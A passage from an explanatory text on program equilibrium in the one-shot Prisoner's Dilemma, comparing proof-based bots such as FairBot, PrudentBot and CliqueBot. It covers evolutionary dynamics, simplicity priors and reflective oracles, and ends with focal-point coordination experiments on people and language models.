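No program on the list is best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues note that for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. They also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 3 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets 1. They doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, but a designer who wants the best program has to decide which opponents are likely enough to plan for.

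### Two programs of the same length

A longer program isn't always safer. CupodBot is FairBot with C and D exchanged, so the two are equally long in any language that treats the names of the moves alike. The table shows the payoffs when both programs have the same limit k on proof length.

| Pairing | Very small k | Large k |
|---|---|---|
| **FairBot against FairBot** | 1 each | 3 each |
| **CupodBot against CupodBot** | 3 each | 1 each |
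| **FairBot against CupodBot** | 4 and 0 | 4 and 0 |

When k is very small, neither program finds any proofs. FairBot then always defects and CupodBot always cooperates, so choosing between them is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. When k is large, FairBot earns three points more than CupodBot, whichever of the two is the opponent.

Critch and colleagues show that CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates with it. Its test therefore protects the other designer from exploitation, rather than its own designer as FairBot's does.

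The shortest-program rule excludes CupodBot because CupodBot is exploitable and, for large k, doesn't cooperate with its own copy. Length alone couldn't exclude it. Alphabetical order would pick FairBot, whose first move is C, but only because of how the moves are named. If they were called "share" and "grab", it would pick CupodBot.

The result for FairBot against CupodBot comes from the symmetry argument described earlier, which Duclaux and colleagues call transposition. Swapping C and D in both programs reverses both moves, because each new search succeeds exactly when the old one did. The swap also turns each of these two programs into the other, so only the players' seats change and their moves must be opposite.

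For the argument to work, exchanging C and D must turn a sentence about FairBot into one about CupodBot. But a sentence of arithmetic refers to a program by a code number, which the exchange doesn't change. Duclaux and colleagues solve this by giving both programs the same code number and naming each one by that number together with the two moves in a particular order. Exchanging the moves reverses their order, which turns FairBot's name into CupodBot's.

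### A population of eight programs

A program that does well in one pairing may do badly in a mixed population. Duclaux and colleagues studied a library of eight programs. Their payoffs were 3 for a lone defector, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for a lone cooperator, each one point lower than the payoffs used here. This difference changes neither the equilibria nor the dynamics, so the figures below add the point back.

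The library contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot, CupodBot and four programs that run their opponent against a test program:

- **TitForTatBot** copies the opponent's move against CooperateBot.
- **DBot** does the opposite of the opponent's move against DefectBot.
- **OBot** cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- **EBot** defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors the opponent's move.

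If designers may choose among these programs at random, there are infinitely many equilibria, all of them blends of 21 "extreme" ones. Both players always cooperate in 16 of these and always defect in four. In the remaining one, players mix CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, and both cooperate 11 times in 18.

The fully cooperative equilibria use only CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and FairBot, and FairBot always has a weight of at least 1/9. This minimum exists because no other program can average more than the equilibrium payoff of 3. DefectBot earns 4 against CooperateBot and 1 against the other two, so CooperateBot's weight can be at most two-thirds. OBot earns 3 against CooperateBot, 4 against TitForTatBot and 1 against FairBot, so TitForTatBot can have at most twice FairBot's weight. FairBot therefore has at least a third of the weight not on CooperateBot, and since that remaining weight is at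 least one-third, FairBot has at least 1/9.

Duclaux and colleagues then simulated how a population changes when programs that earn more than the average become more common. They started from 1,000 randomly chosen mixtures of the eight programs, and every run reached full cooperation. CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and FairBot all survived in 955 runs. FairBot survived in every run, with a final share of at least 15 per cent.

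When the eight programs start with equal shares of the population, FairBot averages 2.88 points, more than any other program, and DefectBot averages 1.75. CooperateBot averages 1.88, but its payoff rises as the programs that exploit it become rarer.

The result was slightly weaker when the library included two "troll" programs, each of which defects against one particular program and cooperates with all others. Full cooperation emerged in 97.5 per cent of runs. Against the troll that targets FairBot, DefectBot scores 4 points and FairBot only 1, which can keep FairBot rare for a very long time. When the library also included CIMCIC and its mirror image, every run reached full cooperation again. CIMCIC makes the same moves as FairBot against the original eight programs, but its text is different, so the troll cooperates with it.

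The second change was to assume that certain proofs about failed searches fit within the length limit, which is an open question. The main analysis assumes that they don't, so FairBot exploits DBot and EBot. If they do fit, FairBot cooperates with both and earns 3 instead of 4 against each. Its average in the equal-shares population falls to 2.63, the same as TitForTatBot's, and 95.9 per cent of runs reach full cooperation.

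A small, hand-picked library of programs can show that cooperation doesn't need a majority of cooperators at the start, and which program sustains cooperation in the mixtures. But the 97.5 and 95.9 per cent figures are shares of randomly drawn mixtures of those programs. They don't estimate how often real designers would end up cooperating, because designers won't submit programs in random proportions.

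Adding a single program can also change the equilibria. None of the libraries contains CliqueBot, Grounded FairBot or PrudentBot. In a population of two-thirds CooperateBots and one-third FairBots, nobody can gain by switching to another of the eight programs. But if PrudentBot were added and could find its proofs about FairBot, it would average 3.67, and the population would no longer be in equilibrium.

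### How cooperation can drift into danger

The simulations also leave out chance and new programs. Once everyone cooperates, CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and FairBot all earn 3, so their shares stop changing. In a real population, shares would keep drifting because designers make copying errors, simplify their code or imitate one another at random.

If one designer in a population of FairBots deletes the proof search, she is left with CooperateBot. She still gets 3 in every game, so others can do the same without lowering their payoff. As long as CooperateBots make up less than two-thirds of the population, a DefectBot would average less than 3. If their share drifts up to 80 per cent, a DefectBot averages 3.4 and spreads.

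Cooperation can recover after the drift. DefectBots hurt CooperateBots more than they hurt FairBots, since a CooperateBot gets 0 against a DefectBot and a FairBot gets 1. Once the CooperateBots are gone, a FairBot gets 1 against a DefectBot and 3 against another FairBot. If a share f of the population are FairBots, they average 1 + 2f, while DefectBots average 1. Even a few surviving FairBots can therefore spread again, provided that their longer code carries no penalty.

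PrudentBots make the first step harder. A CooperateBot gets 0 against a PrudentBot, so CooperateBots can't spread among PrudentBots by drift. But a FairBot earns 3 against a PrudentBot, the same as PrudentBots earn against each other. FairBots could therefore replace PrudentBots by drift, and CooperateBots could then replace FairBots.

PrudentBot also fails to exploit other exploitable programs. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which contains a copy of FairBot's text and cooperates if it can prove its opponent cooperates with FairBot. JustBot makes the same moves as FairBot against every opponent, so PrudentBot cooperates with it. But a program that cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against every other program gets 4 against JustBot. If JustBots became common through drift, this program could spread much as DefectBot does among CooperateBots.

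This kind of drift can't happen in a population of identical CliqueBots. A program that differs from them by even one character gets at most 1 while they get 3, so selection removes it at once. The same strictness makes it hard for strangers to write matching CliqueBots.

### What happens when complexity has a cost

Simpler programs spread faster if complexity itself is a disadvantage. Economists have studied this for the finite automata described earlier, whose users prefer fewer states when payoffs are equal. They use evolutionary models to examine whether a population can resist a small group of newcomers with a different automaton.

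Binmore and Samuelson gave an optimistic answer in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata* (1991; journal version 1992). Under their modified definition of stability, only populations with the highest total payoff survive, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means cooperation in almost every round.

*In defense of DEFECT* (Volij 2001) uses the standard definition and reaches the opposite conclusion, that the only stable machine is the one-state machine that always defects. The proof has the same two steps as the drift argument. For any machine with at least two states that is in equilibrium with its own copy, there is a second machine with the same number of states that plays the same sequence of moves whatever its opponent does. The two machines earn the same against each other as against their own copies, so the second can spread. Once it has, always defecting is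 a best reply to it and needs only one state.

One of Volij's examples shows that the two definitions give simplicity different weight relative to payoffs. Machine A has three states and cooperates until its opponent has defected twice, then defects for ever. Machine B has two states and defects until its opponent cooperates, then cooperates for ever. Two A's cooperate, and so do A and B after the first round, but two B's defect for ever. In a population of 99 per cent A's and 1 per cent B's, A averages 3 points and B averages 2.98.

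Binmore and Samuelson compare these averages first, so A wins however small the share of B's. Complexity matters in their definition only if the averages are exactly equal. Volij instead compares the machines within each encounter. Against A, both machines get the same payoff and B is simpler, so B does better in 99 per cent of encounters. If B's are rare enough, this outweighs the bad outcome when two of them meet. Which definition is more realistic depends on whether the penalty for an extra state is smaller than the loss from rare encounters between newcomers. When newcomers are very rare, even a tiny penalty can exceed that loss.

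*Supergames Played by Finite Automata with Finite Costs of Complexity* (1996) finds that with a fixed cost per state, many levels of cooperation can persist under a weaker definition of stability, which lets newcomers survive if they do no better than the existing machines. But *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) shows that these cooperative populations are open to the same two-step invasion, first by an equally good machine and then by defectors. In its simulations with low costs, populations moved among many levels of cooperation and didn't settle on defection. When costs are low enough, newcomers slightly more complex than a machine that always defects do almost as well as it does, so a population can leave defection by similar steps.

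These results don't carry over directly to programs that read each other. The automata see only each other's moves, so a machine that ignores its opponent can look the same as one that would punish a defector. FairBot has a similar weakness, since it cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with it. CliqueBot would defect against Volij's second machine because that machine's text differs from its own, and PrudentBot would defect against a program that cooperates with everyone because that program would also cooperate with DefectBot.

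### When the test pays for its length

Suppose FairBot loses h points more per game than CooperateBot or DefectBot, perhaps because its proof search takes computing time. If a share d of the population are DefectBots and the rest are FairBots and CooperateBots, CooperateBot averages 3 − 3d and FairBot averages 3 − 2d − h. FairBot does better only if d is greater than h, so if h is 0.05, more than 5 per cent of the population must be DefectBots.

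The better FairBots are at keeping out DefectBots, the less they gain from their test. With h at 0.05, the three programs each earn 2.85 points when the population is about 62 per cent CooperateBots, 33 per cent FairBots and 5 per cent DefectBots. But this balance is unstable under Duclaux and colleagues' dynamics. If there are slightly fewer DefectBots, CooperateBots spread at FairBots' expense, then DefectBots spread among the CooperateBots, and then FairBots recover. Each swing is larger than the last, until too few FairBots are left to recover and DefectBots take over. If h were zero, FairBots could recover from any share above zero. With h at 0.05, they need a share of more than h/2, or 2.5 per cent, even after the CooperateBots are gone.

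A designer who submits one program to one game has a different reason to include a test. The other designer may predict her program, then submit DefectBot if it is CooperateBot or a cooperative program if it is FairBot. Suppose the other designer does this with probability w and otherwise submits FairBot. CooperateBot then earns 3(1 − w) on average and FairBot earns 3 − h, so including the test is better if w is greater than h/3. When h is 0.05, a probability of just under 2 per cent is enough.

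If ε is at most 2/3, Grounded FairBot is as good as FairBot at deterring a designer who predicts it, because the best response is again to cooperate. It also needs no proof checker. If a designer mainly wants to discourage defection, and her program can safely run the other one, this shorter test gives her most of what FairBot would. FairBot's extra length is justified only if she expects to meet many programs that defect whatever she submits, since those programs receive the 3ε.

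## What program a designer should expect to meet

No program is best against every opponent, so a designer needs some expectation of which programs she will meet, even if she knows nothing about the other designer. One proposal is a simplicity prior, which gives shorter opponent programs a higher probability, following the idea behind Solomonoff's prediction method.

### Weighting opponents by length

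A simplicity prior gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n, which is the chance that n tosses of a fair coin would spell it out. Each extra bit therefore halves the weight. The weights have a finite total if no program is the beginning of another, which a language can ensure by marking where each program ends. Dividing each weight by the total gives a probability.

Suppose the designer considers only three opponents, CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot, with probabilities a, b and f. DefectBot earns 4a + b + f on average, and FairBot earns 3a + b + 3f. FairBot therefore earns 2f − a more than DefectBot, so it does at least as well only if f is at least a/2. Since each extra bit of length halves a program's probability, FairBot can be at most one bit longer than CooperateBot.

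FairBot is unlikely to be that short. In Prove, the small language with built-in proof search described earlier, CooperateBot takes one symbol and FairBot takes six. Prove has at least eight symbols, so each needs at least three bits if all are the same length. FairBot is therefore at least 15 bits longer, and CooperateBot gets more than 32,000 times as much weight as FairBot. A different language could reverse this, but then the answer would depend on the choice of language.

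The table gives the payoffs if CooperateBot and DefectBot are four bits long and FairBot is ten. Their weights are then in the ratio 64:64:1.

| Program submitted | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.51 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.49 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.01 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.50 |

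FairBot does worse than DefectBot because it scores one point less against CooperateBot, which the designer expects to meet about half the time. PrudentBot avoids this loss, but it does better than DefectBot by less than 0.02 points. If its proof searches lower its score by more than that, DefectBot is the better choice.

If the list of opponents included a six-bit CliqueBot, the best reply would change to an exact copy of it, with an expected score of 2.54 points, compared with 2.34 for PrudentBot and 2.32 for DefectBot. The shortest CliqueBot is also the most probable one under this prior, so the designer has another reason to follow the shortest-program rule. This reason is weak for realistic programs, because CliqueBot's advantage over DefectBot is twice the probability of meeting its copy, and that probability is negligible if CliqueBot is a hundred bits longer than CooperateBot.

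### Programs that somebody chose

A designer who assumes a prior over raw programs has reason to exploit naive cooperators. That prior describes an opponent whose code came from coin tosses. This may be a reasonable assumption for something like Barasz and colleagues' cold virus, since nobody designed it to play a game.

Someone who submits a program to a game has usually read the rules and can see that CooperateBot gets 0 against DefectBot. CooperateBot should therefore be much rarer among submitted programs than among random ones, and FairBot much more common. Suppose the designer thinks the other program is FairBot with probability m and is otherwise drawn from the three-program prior above. FairBot then earns more on average than DefectBot if m is above about 19 per cent. If m is one half, FairBot averages 2.50, DefectBot 1.74 and PrudentBot 2.75.

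But she can't estimate m without a theory of the other designer, and the simplicity prior was supposed to make such a theory unnecessary. She has to ask why anyone would submit FairBot. A good reason would be that they expect to meet FairBots or similar programs, and that expectation depends partly on what they think she will submit.

She can't avoid this by applying the prior mechanically, because the other designer might do the same. If both submit the best reply to the three-program prior and proof search carries no penalty, both submit PrudentBot and get 3. If proof search carries a penalty of 0.02 points, both submit DefectBot and get 1. This small penalty lowers each designer's score by two points, and neither designer took the other's reasoning into account.

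### Expectations that confirm themselves

Suppose a tenth of all programs are CooperateBots from designers who gave the matter little thought. The other designers choose between FairBot and DefectBot, and a share x of them choose FairBot. FairBots then make up 0.9x of all programs, so FairBot is the better choice if 1.8x is greater than 0.1, which means x is above about 5.6 per cent.

If the thoughtful designers all expect x to be higher than this, they all submit FairBot and average 3 points each. If they all expect x to be lower, they all submit DefectBot and average 1.3. In both cases, their choices make their expectation correct.

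More naive cooperators make the good outcome harder to sustain.

| Share of naive CooperateBots | Share of the other designers who must be expected to choose FairBot |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 30% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% |
| More than two-thirds | No share is enough |

A designer loses much less by wrongly expecting FairBots than by wrongly expecting DefectBots. If a tenth of programs are CooperateBots and the rest are DefectBots, a designer who submits FairBot earns 1.2 instead of the 1.3 that DefectBot would earn. If the other nine tenths are FairBots, a designer who submits DefectBot earns 1.3 instead of the 3 that FairBot would earn.

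The pessimistic expectation is less stable if PrudentBot is also available and finding its proofs doesn't reduce its payoff. When all the other thoughtful designers defect, PrudentBot earns 1.3, the same as DefectBot, so a designer who switches to it alone neither gains nor loses. If some of the others submit FairBot or PrudentBot, it earns more than DefectBot.

The designers can't use a simplicity prior to decide which expectation to adopt, because the programs have the same lengths in both cases and only the designers' beliefs about one another differ.

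### When both players have priors about each other

Game theorists have studied this circularity in repeated games, where players can learn from earlier rounds. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer analyzed players who each have a prior over the other's strategies, update it after every round and play a best reply to it. They proved that even if the players start with different beliefs, play eventually comes as close as one likes to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that each prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategy the other player actually uses.

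This condition is hard to meet, because each player's strategy depends on her own prior. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a simple case in which it holds. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the players consider only strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect for ever. A player who is nearly sure that the other will start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9, which is also one of the strategies they consider. Whatever their priors, two such players end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever. But if they also consider tit-for-tat, the best reply may no longer be among the strategies they consider.

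Adding the missing strategy to one player's prior may not help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that this changes her best reply, which may then be missing from the other player's prior. A simplicity prior over all computable strategies has the same problem. In general no program can compute the best reply to it, so a player who follows that reply is using a strategy the other player hasn't considered.

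Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that *Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduced. A program can ask it whether another program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if the other program also consults the oracle. A program could also ask whether it is itself more likely to output 1 than 0, and then output whichever number the answer implies is less likely. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. Both answers are allowed here because the oracle may give either one when a probability is exactly p.

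The oracle lets a player find her best move with a single question. Suppose she values cooperating at 0.7 and defecting at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. She writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.5 + 1)/2, or 0.6, and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than one half. The oracle answers yes, so she cooperates. If the two moves were equally good, the oracle could answer at random and she would lose nothing.

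A program with access to a reflective oracle can play the best reply to a prior over all programs with the same access. The strategies available to these programs include every computable strategy and the best replies to a wide range of priors over the same class of strategies, including a simplicity prior. No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. It can produce a series of guesses that converge on the right answers, but it can't tell how close they are.

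In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They give a proof for players who know which game they are playing. Players who don't know the game may never reach an equilibrium, because a bad prior can keep them from exploring, as with AIXI. These players do approach an equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, which means acting on hypotheses drawn at random from their current beliefs.

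None of these results guarantees cooperation, since permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

The results also assume that all players consult the same oracle. Suppose two programs each query the oracle for the probability that the other will cooperate, and then cooperate with that probability. Any probability from 0 to 1 is consistent if it is the same for both, so both programs could cooperate under one reflective oracle and defect under another. Wyeth and colleagues' players share an oracle whose answers to such queries are already fixed, which is the kind of prior agreement that two independent designers lack.

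Programs like Grounded FairBot cooperate with each other whichever reflective oracle they use. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability ε > 0, and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as the other program. If their overall probabilities of cooperating are p and q, then p = ε + (1 − ε)q and q = ε + (1 − ε)p. The only solution is p = q = 1.

### Players who also predict themselves

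So far, a player's beliefs about her own strategy have been separate from her beliefs about the other player's, so her move tells her nothing about what the other will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation. Its agents have a prior over whole "universes" that include the agent itself, and they predict their own moves as well as everyone else's. If the prior gives weight to universes in which both players run similar programs, a player can treat her own move as evidence about the other's, much as Hofstadter recommended.

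In one example, two such players repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma, but each cares only about the current round. Each thinks the other is an exact copy of her with probability α, and that otherwise the other's strategy is an independent draw from the same distribution as her own. The players are identical, but they don't know this.

Because they are identical, they always make the same move. Let m be the probability that a strategy from this distribution would have made the moves seen so far. If the players are copies, a single draw accounts for both players' moves, but if they are independent, two draws must both have produced them. The probability that the players are copies, given the moves so far, is therefore

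β = α / (α + (1 − α)m).

With the payoffs used here, cooperating gains a player 2 points if the other is a copy, because she gets 3 instead of 1. It costs her 1 point if the other is independent. She therefore cooperates if 2β is greater than 1 − β, which means that β must be above one third. (The paper pays 2 for mutual cooperation and 3 to a lone defector, so its threshold is one half.)

Suppose α is 0.1, and m starts at 1 and falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after one, two and three rounds of mutual defection. Then β rises from 0.1 to 0.18, 0.27 and 0.36, so both players defect for three rounds and cooperate from then on. They learn that they are probably alike by defecting at the same time. But if a quarter of the strategies always defect against a defector, m never falls below 0.25, so β stays below one third and both players defect forever.

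The paper suggests that a preference for simplicity supports a large α, because two identical agents take roughly half as many bits to describe as two different ones. This is true of any particular pair, but α also depends on the combined weight of all strategies other than a copy, which can be large even if each has a long description. If it takes c bits to specify that the other player is a copy, the ratio of α to 1 − α is only about 2^−c.

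Simplicity also favours always defecting. If that strategy takes d bits to describe, m never falls below about 2^−d. The players eventually cooperate only if 2α > (1 − α)m, so c must be less than d + 1. On this rough calculation, "the other player is a copy" must be less than one bit longer than "always defect", which resembles the earlier limit on FairBot's length.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that a simplicity prior always leads an agent to expect some similarity between itself and its environment, but not that it expects enough similarity to cooperate. The paper also proves that agents in an infinitely repeated game with visible moves approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium" if their priors contain a grain of truth and give every possible history some probability. In such an equilibrium, each agent does as well as it can according to its own beliefs, and nothing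 it observes contradicts them. To show that the grain-of-truth condition can hold, the paper constructs a universal predictor that can reason about agents that use the same predictor.

Lasting cooperation and lasting defection can both be equilibria of this kind. If the agents also have to learn their rewards, any combination of deterministic strategies is an equilibrium for some set of beliefs, because a bad prior can again deter agents from trying anything else.

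A designer in a one-shot game can't learn from earlier rounds, so β equals α. If she were choosing a move, she would need to think it more than one-third likely that the other designer was a copy of her before cooperating. Because she is choosing a program, she can submit a CliqueBot, which checks for a match directly, but her gain depends on the chance that the other designer submits the same file. To estimate that chance, she needs to know which programs other designers tend to think of, and a program's length alone is poor evidence of that.

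## Whether independent designers find the same things conspicuous

Experiments on focal points measure how often people or language models give the same answer without communicating. Most of the questions are about everyday things such as cities and colours, but the results give some idea of how likely two designers are to think of the same program. As before, designers whose CliqueBots match with probability q expect 1 + 2q points each.

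### How often people match

Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Most of them lived around New Haven, Connecticut, so they had similar ideas of how people arrive in New York. When he asked people to match on heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Two people drawn at random from that group would match about 75 per cent of the time.

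These numbers don't show how much the wish to match contributed, because people might say "heads" even if they weren't trying to match. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) therefore compared people who were trying to match with people who were just picking an answer, and found that trying to match made a difference.

Ballestero and colleagues adapted this design in November 2025 with 301 people in the United States. Each answered twelve open questions, such as "name a city" or "name a flower". One group could give any valid answer, a second earned a bonus for matching a random partner, and a third earned a bonus for differing from a random partner. Two people gave the same answer 14 per cent of the time when any valid answer would do, 31 per cent when trying to match and 4 per cent when trying to differ.

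Success depended heavily on the question. Rose was the most common choice of flower in the first two groups, chosen by 49 per cent of those picking and 84 per cent of those trying to match. Judging by the most common answers, two people trying to match would succeed about 71 per cent of the time with flowers but only about 30 per cent with cities, where half chose New York and nearly a quarter chose Paris.

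People also changed their answers to use what they had in common. April was the most popular month among those picking, chosen by 12 per cent. Among those trying to match, 36 per cent chose November, probably because the experiment took place then, and 29 per cent chose January. Designers could similarly settle on a program that everyone was discussing when they wrote their code, but a designer working a year later might not think of it.

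The answers about numbers matter for the shortest-program rule. If people trying to match look for the simplest option, they should choose 1, as two-fifths of Schelling's respondents did. In the 2025 experiment, only 22 per cent chose 1, while 33 per cent chose 2. Simplicity was evidently not the most conspicuous property to everyone, even with a choice this easy.

Design teams may coordinate better than individual designers. *Groups Outperform Individuals in Tacit Coordination by Using Consensual and Disjunctive Salience* reports three experiments in which groups coordinated with other groups more successfully than individuals did with other individuals. One reason was that groups tended to adopt the answer most of their members favoured, which is a good guide to what is popular. If 70 per cent of designers think first of one program and 30 per cent of another, two individuals who each submit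 their first thought will match 58 per cent of the time. Two teams of three that decide by majority vote will match 66 per cent of the time, and two teams of five 73 per cent.

### How they do it

Researchers know more about how often people match than about how they reason. Bardsley and colleagues ran two experiments, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham, with about fifty people in each. Participants chose from short lists. Some simply picked an option, some guessed what another person would choose, and some tried to match a partner.

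Aharon and colleagues report average results as a score, the matching rate multiplied by the number of options. Choosing at random gives a score of 1. On a question with five options, a score of 5 means that everyone agreed.

| | Picking | Guessing | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam** | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| **Nottingham** | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

If people match by predicting each other's first inclinations, as cognitive hierarchy theory holds, they should give similar answers when guessing and when trying to match. The Nottingham scores fit this fairly well. In Amsterdam, people agreed much more when they tried to match than when they guessed, as one would expect if they were using team reasoning and looking for a rule that would work for both players.

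*Focal Points Revisited* (2017) tests another individualistic explanation, in which each player makes the best reply to someone who chooses uniformly at random. According to the paper, how people coordinate is "not firmly established", so a designer can't safely assume that the other designer will use a particular method.

Players can also be drawn to an option because it is worse than the others. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (2008), in *On the Role of Non-equilibrium Focal Points as Coordination Devices*, gave players a large table with thirty equivalent ways to coordinate, each paying both players 100 points, and then made one outcome unique by lowering its payoff to 46, 87 or 99. Either player could then have gained by switching from that outcome to one that still paid 100.

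The odd payoff still helped players to coordinate. Some coordinated on it, and others used it to pick out a small set of closely related outcomes that paid 100. The effect depended on the size of the odd payoff and grew when players had time to adjust their choices. This somewhat supports the earlier suggestion that designers facing nine indistinguishable CliqueBots might sensibly choose a slightly flawed tenth. It also suggests that one designer might choose the flawed program while the other chose a reliable one listed next to it, so their choices would not match.

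### When interests conflict

Schelling also tried heads or tails with unequal prizes. If both players chose heads, player A got $3 and player B got $2. If both chose tails, the prizes were reversed, and if they differed, they got nothing. Sixteen of 22 people in A's position chose heads, as did 15 of 22 in B's, although B would have preferred tails. If everyone had chosen the side with their own larger prize, no pair would have matched. With the choices people actually made, a random pair would match about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent when the prizes were equal.

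Later experiments have found that focal points help players coordinate mainly in games where their interests agree. The economists Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich reported in 2008 that even a very small difference in payoffs can cause large coordination failures.

Two designers who want (3, 3) and care only about the points have no such conflict over which CliqueBot to use. But a company that has published its own CliqueBot may prefer that everyone else adopt it. Two companies may each hold out for their own file even if each values having its file adopted at only a tenth of a point and would lose two points by failing to match.

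Aharon and colleagues tested language models in a game with more serious conflicts. Two players sit at different positions on a nine-by-nine board with several valuable discs. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to herself or the other player. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Claiming every disc is therefore a bad strategy if the other player does the same.

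The human data came from an earlier experiment with 93 students. Over all the boards, two people together earned about 51 points. Replacing one of them with a program that gave each disc to the nearer player raised the total to about 66 or 76, depending on the seat. Replacing one with a program that claimed every disc lowered the total to between 26 and 30, and two such programs together lost about 42 points. With a language model in one seat, the total was about 61, so the models behaved much more like the program that used distance than the one that claimed every disc.

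Distance worked as a focal point because both players could see it and it divided the discs between them. Program designers seeking a lopsided outcome such as (1.5, 3.5) would need a similar clue to who should get the larger share, but the payoff table used here doesn't provide one because it treats both players alike.

### Similar habits and deliberate matching in language models

Ballestero and colleagues asked sixteen language models the same twelve questions, fifty times each in every condition. The models included Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open-weight models, so the results describe systems that developers have since replaced. Each model played against independent copies of itself and against the other models.

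| | Picking | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two people** | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| **Two copies of one model** | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| **Two different models** | 37% | 53% | 9% |

If designers matched on a CliqueBot file as often as these players matched on everyday answers, the average score would be 1.62 points each for two people, 2.06 for two different models and 2.44 for two copies of one model.

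Most of the agreement between models was there before they tried to match. Copies of the same model agreed 58 per cent of the time with no reason to, and trying added 14 percentage points. Different models agreed 37 per cent of the time, and trying added 16 points. People started much lower, and trying more than doubled their rate. Pairs of models that agreed more often without trying also tended to match more often when they tried. Copies that were trying to differ still agreed more than a quarter of the time.

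Results differed widely between models. DeepSeek-70B doubled its agreement with its own copies, from 37 to 74 per cent, by trying to match. Gemma3-27B agreed with its copies 92 per cent of the time when picking, 92 per cent when trying to match and 93 per cent when trying to differ, so its success at matching came almost entirely from habit. Three of the sixteen models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, matched their copies less often when they tried to than when they simply picked. Looking for a better answer can lead a model away from the one its copies would have given anyway.

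Most models, though, did change their answers when they tried to match. Their most common city was Tokyo when they were just picking, but Paris when they were trying to match. The number 1 rose from 6 per cent of answers to 79 per cent, overtaking 7, which had been the most popular. The models were thus much more likely than people to treat the smallest number as the obvious choice. This is mildly encouraging for the shortest-program rule among designers who rely on language models.

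The results for letters were less encouraging. When the models tried to match, 50 per cent of their answers were E, the most common letter in English, and 46 per cent were A, the first letter of the alphabet. Each choice follows a sensible rule, but two of these answers picked at random would match slightly less than half the time. Program designers could split in the same way between the most famous CliqueBot and the shortest one.

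A separate model classified the models' written reasoning. The share of texts that mentioned what the other player would choose, or options that stood out, was 68 percentage points higher when the models were trying to match, but agreement between copies was only 14 points higher. A model can therefore describe the right strategy without finding the answer its partner will find. Telling the models that they faced an exact copy of themselves or a person had little effect on how often they matched.

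The researchers also asked each model to list up to a hundred valid answers and then choose one at random. If two copies had written the same lists and chosen truly at random, they would have agreed about 2 per cent of the time on average. Copies of the same model agreed 12 per cent of the time, and different models agreed 4 per cent of the time. Copies of a model that tried to choose at random among several tied CliqueBots might therefore match more often than the earlier calculations assumed. A designer could strengthen this effect by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its output varies. In the experiment, the lowest settings increased agreement between copies in all three conditions.

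### What models miss

Ballestero and colleagues' open questions let models rely on their habits, but the lists from Amsterdam and Nottingham were harder. Aharon and colleagues gave these lists to more than twenty models, shuffling the options, and concentrated on seven large ones from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. With their answers pooled, the seven models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, both at guessing and at trying to match.

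Models from the same family matched better with each other than with models from other families. On the Nottingham questions, the Llama models scored 2.50 when trying to match and the Qwen models scored 2.14, compared with 2.18 for people. Designers who use related models may therefore have an advantage that disappears when their programs are paired with programs from designers who use other models.

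The models failed on some questions that people found easy. One asked for a choice between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People trying to match agreed 87 per cent of the time, mostly on money. The models often chose chocolate and agreed 54 per cent of the time, slightly less than when they weren't trying to match. Another question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People tended to choose 2000, which stands apart, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

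This kind of cleverness could be a problem for program designers. A model that knows a lot about logic might choose a FairBot because of an unusual property of its proof system, which another designer would never think of as a reason. It could justify many choices this way, just as one GPT-oss model chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year.

More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-oss-120B sometimes wrote a long analysis and then chose the first option on the list, assuming another model would do the same. The researchers had shuffled the options, so the first one differed from run to run.

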